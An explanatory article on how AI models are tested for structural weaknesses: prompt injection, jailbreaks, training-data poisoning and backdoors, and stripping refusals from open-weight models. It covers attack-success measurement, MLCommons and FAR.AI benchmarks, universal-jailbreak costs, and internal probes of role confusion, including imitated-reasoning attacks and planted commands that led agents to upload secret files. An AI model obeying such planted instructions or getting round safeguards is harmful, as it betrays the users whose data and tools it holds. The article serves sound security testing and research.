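# Testing AI models for known structural vulnerabilities to attack

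## What a structural vulnerability is and what a test for one must show

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. The developer tunes a network's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, on a very large body of text, then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A structural vulnerability is a weakness that follows from the model's architecture, training method or data, so fixing one instance leaves the rest. Other faults are isolated, and the developer can correct them one at a time.

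An attack class is the set of all attacks that exploit the same weakness, however they are worded or delivered. A susceptibility test is a procedure for showing whether a given attack class can break a given model. Developers run these tests before release, and outside auditors run them to check the developers' claims. Both must then decide what conclusions the results support.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, sorts AI weaknesses into 31 classes and advises organisations to treat some of them as standing risks rather than as bugs awaiting a patch. These weaknesses arise from statistical learning rather than a coding error, and they can persist from one model version to the next. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since conventional computing also has architectural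 weaknesses, as the study notes. But an ordinary bug usually has a location in the code, which makes a great difference to testing.

### An ordinary bug and a structural one

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In a SQL injection attack, a visitor to a website types a fragment of a command into a field that asks for something like a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs the result. One such field can be enough to let an attacker copy or alter everything in the database. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats the text as data whatever it contains. This covers even inputs that nobody has thought of yet. It is also easy to test for, because a reviewer can read the source code to see whether the program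 uses parameterised queries, without mounting an attack.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC thought two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now calls the comparison dangerous, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands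 and data differently, but a language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens and processes them all in the same way.

Researchers have tried to make models keep instructions separate from data. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes "structured queries", a method from the University of California, Berkeley, which puts instructions and data into distinct formats and trains a model to respect the difference. This makes some injections less likely to succeed. But training only makes the model likely to respect the difference, whereas a database engine enforces it as a rule. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked this method, which they call StruQ, and eleven other defences, and broke all twelve either fully or substantially.

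David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He hedges this conclusion, and his argument concerns current models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) find that models tell speakers apart more by style than by label. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, they expect defence to remain a game of "whack-a-mole" unless models acquire a real perception of who is speaking. The weakness may therefore not be permanent, but there is much less doubt that current language models have it.

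### Four attack classes

Prompt injection is one of four classes that serve as examples from here on. The property it exploits is the single stream of text.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Nasr and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include a chat message in which the user imitates the developer's instructions. Jailbreaks exploit the fact that refusal is a learned response to requests in ordinary language, and training covers only some of the endless ways to phrase a request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak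 in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each tester sets its own threshold for "most".

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* classifies it as an intervention in training, separate from attacks on a finished model in use. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Data poisoning exploits the fact that training fits the weights to whatever text it is given, regardless of who wrote the text or why. Alhajjar and colleagues rate training data as the component with the greatest overall risk, since a weakness planted there spreads to every deployment of the model. In October 2025, UK AISI reported that its work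 with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Backdoors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so any number of ordinary test questions may fail to reveal one.

The last class arises because some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. The new owner can remove the model's refusals by changing its weights, without having to trick it. According to UK AISI, basic techniques do this cheaply, and the owner can also switch off any separate monitoring model that came with the release. The developer can't patch a downloaded copy because it doesn't host it. The attack is almost certainly possible, so a tester mainly needs to find out how much it costs and how dangerous the model is without its refusals.

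### Three questions that people run together

"Is this model vulnerable to prompt injection?" sounds like one question. It is at least three:

1. Do models of this kind have the weakness?
2. Does this checkpoint, meaning this one saved version of the weights, show it?
3. Can an attacker exploit it in this deployment?

An argument from design, such as the comparison with SQL injection, can go a long way towards settling whether a kind of model has a weakness, but it cannot predict how a particular model will do in a test. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks, several hundred thousand prompts in all, under the same conditions on four leading language models that share the same structural weakness. It estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok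 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports the figures, adds that this better result is "not a certificate of safety", since it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

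According to the same announcement, every weakness found has a known defence, and security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". FAR.AI is talking about known attacks on particular products, while David C is talking about a kind of system, so both could be right. This difference resolves most of the apparent contradiction with the NCSC and RAND. It would be wrong to infer that the developer of a well-defended product has removed the weakness, or that the weakness makes every product equally easy to break.

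FAR.AI tested safeguards as a whole, which can include input and output filters and monitors of the model's reasoning, as well as refusal training. Its prices therefore apply to the weights and the safeguards around them together. A tester who uses a public interface will usually be testing the whole system too, and will not know which layer stopped an attack. If a customer later runs the same checkpoint without the filters, the old result no longer applies.

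### An assistant that reads email

An assistant that summarises its owner's email may also be able to search her files and send replies. Models of this kind have the weakness, and no test is needed to establish this, because a stranger's message arrives in the same stream as the owner's instructions. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of the danger, in which an email invitation enabled attackers to locate the target, take data and turn on a boiler.

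Finding out whether this checkpoint shows the weakness requires attacking it. A tester could plant instructions in a set of messages, have the assistant summarise the mailbox, and count how often it follows the planted instructions. Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a web page instead of a mailbox. They asked an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets to summarise the page, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. They ran 100 attacks. Standard injections succeeded between 0 and 2% of the time on every model except the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Success rates can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more between two checkpoints with the same structural weakness. When the experimenters added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and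 70% on every model in the experiment. The low rates for standard injections were accurate, but they did not predict how the models would respond to other attacks of the same class.

Whether an attacker can exploit the weakness in this deployment depends on what the assistant can reach. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a tricked assistant may expose information from connected systems, misuse its tools, take actions that nobody intended, and keep malicious content in memory, where it affects later conversations. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant holds. He favours the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Since anyone can send an email, an assistant reading mail from strangers could not then search files or send replies. Such a rule is a compensating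 control, a limit around the model that reduces the harm from a weakness that remains in it. But The Record, reporting on David C's post, notes that a person who made one such proposal conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

With the rule in place, even the checkpoint that obeyed 26% of injections could do little worse than give its owner a false summary. Without the rule, a checkpoint that obeyed only 1% could still leak her files. Assessing the risk therefore requires both testing the checkpoint to estimate how often the assistant will misbehave and reviewing its privileges to determine what harm it could do.

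### What an attack success rate counts

The percentages above are attack success rates, meaning the share of valid attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An attack success rate depends on the attacker, the number of tries and whoever grades the answers, as well as on the model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published success rates count a harmful request as a success if any one of many attempts at it worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392. One published comparison credited a new jailbreak method with 89% against 31% for an older one, but it had sampled 392 responses per request for the new method and only one for the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues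 also gave Llama 2 7B Chat a set of supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a highly random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

The same arithmetic applies to the email assistant. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred messages has a 63% chance that at least one works. The 63% figure is more useful than the 1% figure to anyone defending the mailbox.

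The judge, usually another language model, introduces errors of its own. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The rate one should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that attackers actually break half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successful attacks on the first system and overcounts them on the second. The second system would look less safe only because of the judge's errors.

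Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if the goals, the conditions of attack and the standard of success match and the measurements are valid. A measurement is not valid if it counts answers to harmless requests as failures. In one well-known set of test requests, the category for forbidden political activity held ten items, of which only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A rate from one-message attacks also cannot substitute for a rate from longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, measured both and found gaps ranging from −34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

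### What the attacker can see and knows

Access is one of those conditions. An attacker or tester with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and internal activations. Nasr and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which an attacker with black-box access also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. White-box access lets a tester compute which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, but Nasr and colleagues find such methods still unreliable on language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Testers do need white-box access to examine what goes on inside a model.

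Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker designs them with knowledge of the defence. These are called adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection. One uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The stock attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Across all twelve defences in the study, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

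These experiments assume, as is customary in computer security, that the attacker has ample computing power and knows how the system works. This assumption undervalues defences that only make attacks much more laborious, which is still of some use. UK AISI's expert needed 10 minutes to break one system with a publicly known jailbreak, and over 7 hours to devise a new one for another system released six months later. A test that recorded only whether each system was broken would give both the same result.

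### Three views of testing

People draw three different conclusions from these difficulties. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, would still test by attacking, but more systematically, sorting the attacks by how they act on the model and running each system both with and without them. Ye and colleagues instead look inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from its internal activations. They try to measure the weakness before any attack has succeeded. The third view is that one should assume the weakness exists, because no test can show that a model is free of it. The most formal defence of this view is a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. David C takes nearly the same position on prompt injection.

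## The case for testing by attack

The case for testing by attack is that a successful attack shows a weakness directly. If a model that normally refuses to help break into a computer network gives that help under attack, the tester has seen it fail. The tester doesn't have to infer the weakness from the model's design or internal activations, or know what caused it. For example, an agent that uploads its owner's secrets to a stranger has failed whether or not Ye and colleagues are right that models tell speakers apart by style.

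Outsiders can also run such a test, because it needs only black-box access. This matters most for the leading commercial models, whose developers keep the weights private. An auditor needs the developer's help to examine such a model's activations, but can attack the model through the interface that customers use.

Attacks also reveal differences that someone reasoning only from a model's design would miss. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, compared two successive versions of Grok. Ten attacks reliably broke the older version's safeguards on biological weapons, and none broke the newer version's. In the other four domains tested, the newer version was at least as easy to break as the older one.

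A single successful attack shows only that one prompt worked once. To draw conclusions about a whole attack class, a tester has to decide which attacks represent it, how often to try them and what counts as success. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and declined to pool the results, because the studies differed too much in their benchmarks, assumed attackers and judges. The MLCommons method is meant to settle these decisions in advance.

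### A class-level test, step by step

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) sets out the method. It covers jailbreaks that consist of a single text message from someone with black-box access. It leaves out longer conversations, instructions hidden in documents, data poisoning and changes to the weights, so it deals with only one of the four attack classes described earlier, which it divides into narrower classes.

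The tester starts from a taxonomy that sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt gets past the safeguards. Many older schemes sort them by the harm that results. A category such as "policy evasion" then holds attacks that call for quite different defences, and a high failure rate in it doesn't tell the developer what to repair. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
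- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, or wrap the request in role-play.
- Composition and ordering spreads the request over the arrangement of a prompt's parts.

The tester assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on its dominant mechanism. Two people applying the rules separately should choose the same category. If an attack could go in two categories, the tester would count it twice, and the test would seem to cover more than it does. The drawback is that the method excludes attacks that mix several mechanisms with none clearly dominant.

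Nobody can try every possible wording, so the tester samples attacks from every family. Informal collections contain many role-play attacks because role-play jailbreaks get the most publicity. A tester who relied on such a collection would learn mostly about role-play. The model's score could also change from year to year just because the collection had changed.

When one variant would not represent a mechanism well, the tester prepares several, using documented procedures with recorded settings. A model may have learned to refuse one well-known template but still be vulnerable to the same trick in other words, and a test with a single variant could not reveal this.

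The tester now runs the same harmful requests twice. The baseline run sends them as they are, and the attacked run sends them after the jailbreak has transformed them. The same judging criteria apply to both. MLCommons defines the resilience gap as

share of safe responses at baseline − share of safe responses under attack.

Without the baseline, a tester could blame the attack for answers that the model would have given anyway. A model that answers a fifth of harmful requests both with and without the jailbreak is unsafe, but the jailbreak made no difference. But in an earlier draft of the benchmark, MLCommons found substantial gaps between scores with and without jailbreaks, even in models with strong baseline scores.

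Finally, the tester reports the results separately for each mechanism.

### What an average can hide

The following figures are invented. They show two imaginary systems facing the same 1,000 attacks, most of which use role-play or other overt carriers.

| Family (invented data) | Attacks tried | Successes against system A | Successes against system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 200 | 12 (6%) | 2 (1%) |
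| Encoding abuse | 50 | 3 (6%) | 50 (100%) |
| Overt carriers | 600 | 36 (6%) | 6 (1%) |
| Composition and ordering | 150 | 9 (6%) | 2 (1%) |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |

Both systems have an attack success rate of 6%, but an attacker who tries encoding gets through system B every time. System B's developer needs to make one specific repair, perhaps adding a filter that decodes messages before checking them, while system A's developer has to address every type of attack, because each one occasionally succeeds.

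Balancing the sample, with 250 attacks from each family, would help. At the same success rates, system B's average would rise to about 26% and system A's would stay at 6%. The averages would then show that system B is weaker, but readers would still need the separate rows to see which families of attack it is weak against.

### The first full run

MLCommons published the method in February without scores, because it did not yet know how reliable its automated judge was on each family of attacks and feared that the numbers would be misleading. In October, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported the first complete run in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, and analysed the results of eleven attacks.

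Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, an average resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The category of role-play and templates had one of the two highest average success rates, along with "wrappers and schemas", which puts the request inside a structured format. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a trial, and then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely, so that attacks would have safe behaviour to break. The baseline figure therefore does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

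The gap differed sharply between smaller and larger models. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion weights each, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. They may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless messages. Because a system that does nothing is trivially safe, Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores.

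The run carries out only part of the February plan. It includes at least one attack from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, but does not cover all seventeen narrower mechanisms within them. Because there are only eleven attacks, the result for a category may depend on a single attack. MLCommons also pools the results for each category across all eight models, so a reader can learn that role-play works well in general, but not whether a specific model has a row of results like system B's.

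Outsiders need permission to repeat some of these tests exactly, though they can freely run similar ones. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an academic benchmark, archives successful jailbreaks so that other researchers can rerun them. MLCommons, by contrast, withholds its prompts because developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts, and attackers could use them. Authorised auditors can see the full evidence, and one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. FAR.AI similarly gives its unredacted report only to approved applicants, such as governments, developers and established researchers. I think these restrictions weaken the claim that the tests are repeatable but don't refute it, since a benchmark with public prompts may soon measure little more than whether developers have trained on them.

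### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Unlike MLCommons, which tries to isolate mechanisms, FAR.AI combines them. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen an attack, for instance by giving the model a persona, disguising the text or asking a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by one experienced specialist on the flagship models of four companies.

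The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous in itself, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have taken over two million trials, so the testers filtered the attacks. An attack first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 new ones. An attack that passed both screens counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of all 72 requests in the domain. The filter should lose few good attacks, since one with a 75% chance of success on each request has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen.

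Timm and colleagues found these numbers of universal jailbreaks:

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

About 77% of the specialist's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The attacks produced these results, since the models rarely complied with the requests alone. When the testers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

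The totals count any attack that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies' interfaces blocked more than 80% of the biology requests sent without an attack before they reached the model, which may explain why the report records none there. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every request sent without an attack in every domain, so its total of zero reflects the whole system and not the weights alone.

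Random attacks had a low success rate, but they mostly exposed the same weak points as the specialist's attacks, which succeeded more often. Across the ten pairings of the two breakable models with the five domains, random and expert-guided success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A team without such a specialist could probably use random attacks to find where a model is weak, but would underestimate how weak it is.

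Combining techniques makes it harder to tell which one made an attack succeed. Timm and colleagues compare the success rate of random attacks that include a given technique with the rate of those that don't. Because they chose the techniques independently, the difference estimates how much each one adds. This provides some of the diagnostic information that MLCommons gets from its one-category rule, while keeping the mixed attacks that MLCommons leaves out. Some techniques helped across models and domains, while others helped in some cases and hindered in others.

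The test omits attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's count for that model was zero.

### Cost to break as a measure

Models that all break eventually can still differ in how much effort it takes to break them. That difference also affects what an attacker will do, since someone refused by one model can try another that is easier to break.

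The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten successes may be ten versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend by trying candidates in random order until one proved reliable:

expected cost = *c* × *n* × (*N* ÷ Σ*w*) × *r*

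Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *n* is the expected number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate is first screened with 8 attempts, and those that pass get 95 more. *N* is the number of candidates, and *w* is each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the longer test, so *N* ÷ Σ*w* is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try to find one that passes both. The factor *r* raises the cost when the successful candidates are very similar, because they then provide fewer independent ways to attack the model.

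The price depends heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the simple average is $24, the formula gives $206, and an attacker who skipped the screen would pay $954. The order of the four models stays the same throughout, with Grok 4.5 cheapest to attack and Gemini 3.1 Pro next. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound calculated from failed attacks. It is the same for every model and domain in which no attack succeeded, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more to attack.

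These prices are better for comparing models than for predicting an attacker's budget. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the formula leaves out labour and the chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The cost to break a model also depends on what the developer charges, so doubling the model's price would double that cost without improving the safeguards.

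Measuring expert time avoids that problem. UK AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with over 7 hours uses this measure, and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse at about 5 hours. But the hours depend on who the expert is, so another team would find them harder to reproduce than the results of an automated search.

### Errors by the automated judge

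All these results depend on which answers count as successes. There are far too many answers for people to read, so researchers use an automated judge, which is the weakest part of the method. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require the answer to achieve the harmful aim.

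FAR.AI's judge is strict. It uses a language model to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content from a prepared list, and the answer must pass on all three. It doesn't check whether the instructions would work. Timm and colleagues tested the judge against human labels for 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The true error rates may be higher, because reviewers took a second look only at the 84 answers on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed. They changed 18 of those labels to match the judge's, but could not catch mistakes that the judge and labeller had both made.

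Such errors have a large effect near a threshold. By the earlier formula for the expected observed rate, an attack with a true success rate of 90% would score about 69%, and it would need a true rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. These figures assume that the judge errs equally often on every attack, which is unlikely to be exactly right, and ten attacks did pass in biology against the older Grok. Still, the totals of 448 and 249 are more likely to be too low than too high, and the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it looks.

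MLCommons found the opposite tendency in its own run, where the judges too often called safe answers unsafe. The paired design removes part of this error. If the judge has the same error rates with and without the jailbreak, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so false alarms cannot create a gap where none exists. But jailbreaks often change the form of the answer as well as the request, which can change the judge's error rates. For example, if 10% of answers are unsafe in both runs and the judge catches 90% of them, but its false alarm rate rises from 5% on plain answers to 10% on oddly formatted ones, the benchmark would show a gap of 4.5 points even though the jailbreak produced no more unsafe answers. An error of that size would matter, because the actual average gap was 7.57 points.

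For this reason Maple and colleagues proposed in February to measure the judge's reliability separately for each family of attacks, since a judge that is accurate overall can still be unreliable for one mechanism. The October version adds several safeguards. The judge decodes disguised answers before scoring them, and MLCommons uses several language models as judges and calibrates them against human labels. Each answer also gets two separate scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. An answer that condemns a bombing and then explains how to carry it out scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so the condemnation does not lower the score for the instructions. Separate rules for each category of harm then turn the scores into a verdict.

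These measures have not yet solved the problem. MLCommons dropped a twelfth attack from the analysis because its judge could not handle it, and the judge's overall error rate is still above target. The judge also returns only a yes or a no, so Maple and colleagues cannot calculate a margin of error that includes the judge's uncertainty. They will not publish each model's results by category of harm or attack until they can.

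## The case for testing inside the model

An attack test covers only the attacks somebody has written. Advocates of testing inside the model want to measure the weakness itself by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token while producing an output. If a tester could find the property an attack class exploits and measure how strongly a model has it, the result should apply even to attacks nobody has written yet. It should also show the developer why the model fails, which a list of successful prompts often doesn't. A reviewer who checks a program for parameterised queries already has both advantages, and internal testing tries to provide something similar for a system without readable source code.

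Ye and colleagues give a reason to think that attack tests can mislead. A model can resist a command hidden in a web page in two ways. It can register that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, which they call role perception, or it can recognise that the command resembles attacks it met in training, which they call attack memorisation. Role perception would protect a model however an attacker phrased the command, while memorisation protects it only against familiar attacks. On a test made up of familiar attacks, a model using either method would get the same good score.

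### Measuring separation from behaviour

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier attempt to measure this property, using a separation score based only on the model's outputs. The tester starts with an instruction, such as a request to summarise an article, and the article as data. The tester then adds a short, harmless request with a known answer, placing it among the instructions in one run and inside the data in a second. A model that perfectly separates instructions from data answers the extra request in the first run and only processes it as text in the second.

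In the general definition, *s* is the instruction, *d* the data and *x* the extra request, and *g* gives the model's probabilities for its possible outputs. The score is the average difference *D* between the two runs:

separation = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

In practice the tester looks for a "witness", a word that should appear in the output only if the model has answered the extra request. The score is then

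(cases with the witness when *x* is in the instructions but not when *x* is in the data) ÷ (cases with the witness when *x* is in the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 extra requests when they appear in the instructions, and answers 360 of those 900 when they appear in the data. It leaves the other 540 unanswered in the data, so its separation score is 540 ÷ 900, or 60%. The 100 requests it didn't answer in the instructions don't count, so a model can't get a high score by failing to understand the requests.

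This test is attractive because it needs only black-box access and replaces the fallible judge of harmful answers with a simple search for a word. But a low score doesn't reveal why the model failed. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that obeys a request in the data may have mistaken the source of the text, or may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Each case would need a different repair. A high score can also be ambiguous. Ye and colleagues cite work in which models trained to keep instructions and data apart learned to rely on the position of the text instead.

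### How a role probe works

Chat software wraps each stretch of text that a model receives in labels called role tags. The five usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user (the person's messages), reasoning (the model's private reasoning), assistant (the model's replies), and tool (material from outside sources such as web pages). The tags are meant to determine how much authority the text has. Role confusion occurs when text that imitates a role gains that role's authority despite its tag.

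To measure it, Ye and colleagues needed a probe that had learned only the effect of the tags. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training one because text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so the probe could learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. The researchers therefore took web text that wasn't from conversations and wrapped the same passages in each of the five tags. Since the words were identical, only the tag could account for any systematic difference in the activations. They then trained the probe, a linear classifier, to predict the tag around each token from a weighted sum of its activations. They used 1,250 training sequences for each model.

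For every token, the finished probe gives a probability for each role. The probability of the reasoning role is called CoTness, after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning:

CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning role | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, usually taken from a middle layer. Userness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles.

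Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3%, and the replies 5%. The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, but the reasoning still averaged 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The style of the text was producing the same internal effect as the tag, and it outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

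Ye and colleagues found the same thing when they took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is how a command hidden in a web page reaches an agent. Across four open-weight models, these messages had a Userness of 76 to 88%, and their Toolness never exceeded 20%. This measurement involves no attack and no judge, so it comes closer than anything in the previous section to measuring a structural weakness directly.

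### From role confusion to successful attacks

A strange internal score matters little unless it is connected to what models do. Ye and colleagues tested that connection with the imitated reasoning attack mentioned earlier, which leads a model to treat an outsider's argument as its own conclusion. They ran it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the attack, or with standard jailbreaks, the models complied at most 4% of the time. Imitated reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% on the most resistant model to more than 80% on three others.

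Two further experiments make it unlikely that the invented reasoning worked by persuading the models. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63% success). When another model rewrote the invented reasoning in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%. A partial rewrite for gpt-oss-20b lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and success from 61% to 26%.

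The probe can also estimate an attack's chance of success before the model produces any output. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the invented text in 626 attempts, half in the imitated style and half rewritten, and grouped the attempts by score. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest.

Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis for ordinary prompt injection, again using the agent that summarises a web page with a planted command. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates that made different claims about who was speaking. They measured Userness on the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Success rose with Userness even among templates that made the same claim about the speaker.

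These differences are large, but they were measured under favourable conditions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the method works only when a linear classifier can tell roles apart. Every model they tried separated user text from replies well, but fewer separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b did so unusually well. They also report that leading closed models now mostly resist attacks that imitate reasoning, so the 60% rate describes models from late 2025. These models seem to resist by distrusting their own reasoning when it sounds wrong, which would be more memorisation and would leave the role confusion in place.

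### Does role confusion cause the failure?

Role confusion could correlate with successful attacks without causing them. For example, a persuasive style might raise CoTness and separately make the model comply. In that case, training the model to lower its CoTness score on outside text would improve the score without fixing the weakness.

Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tried activation steering, which adds chosen numbers to the model's activations without changing the text. Pushing the activations towards the probe's reasoning role hardly changed the model's behaviour. But a positive control, a push designed specifically to make the model comply, barely worked either, so the method could not have detected a causal link even if there was one.

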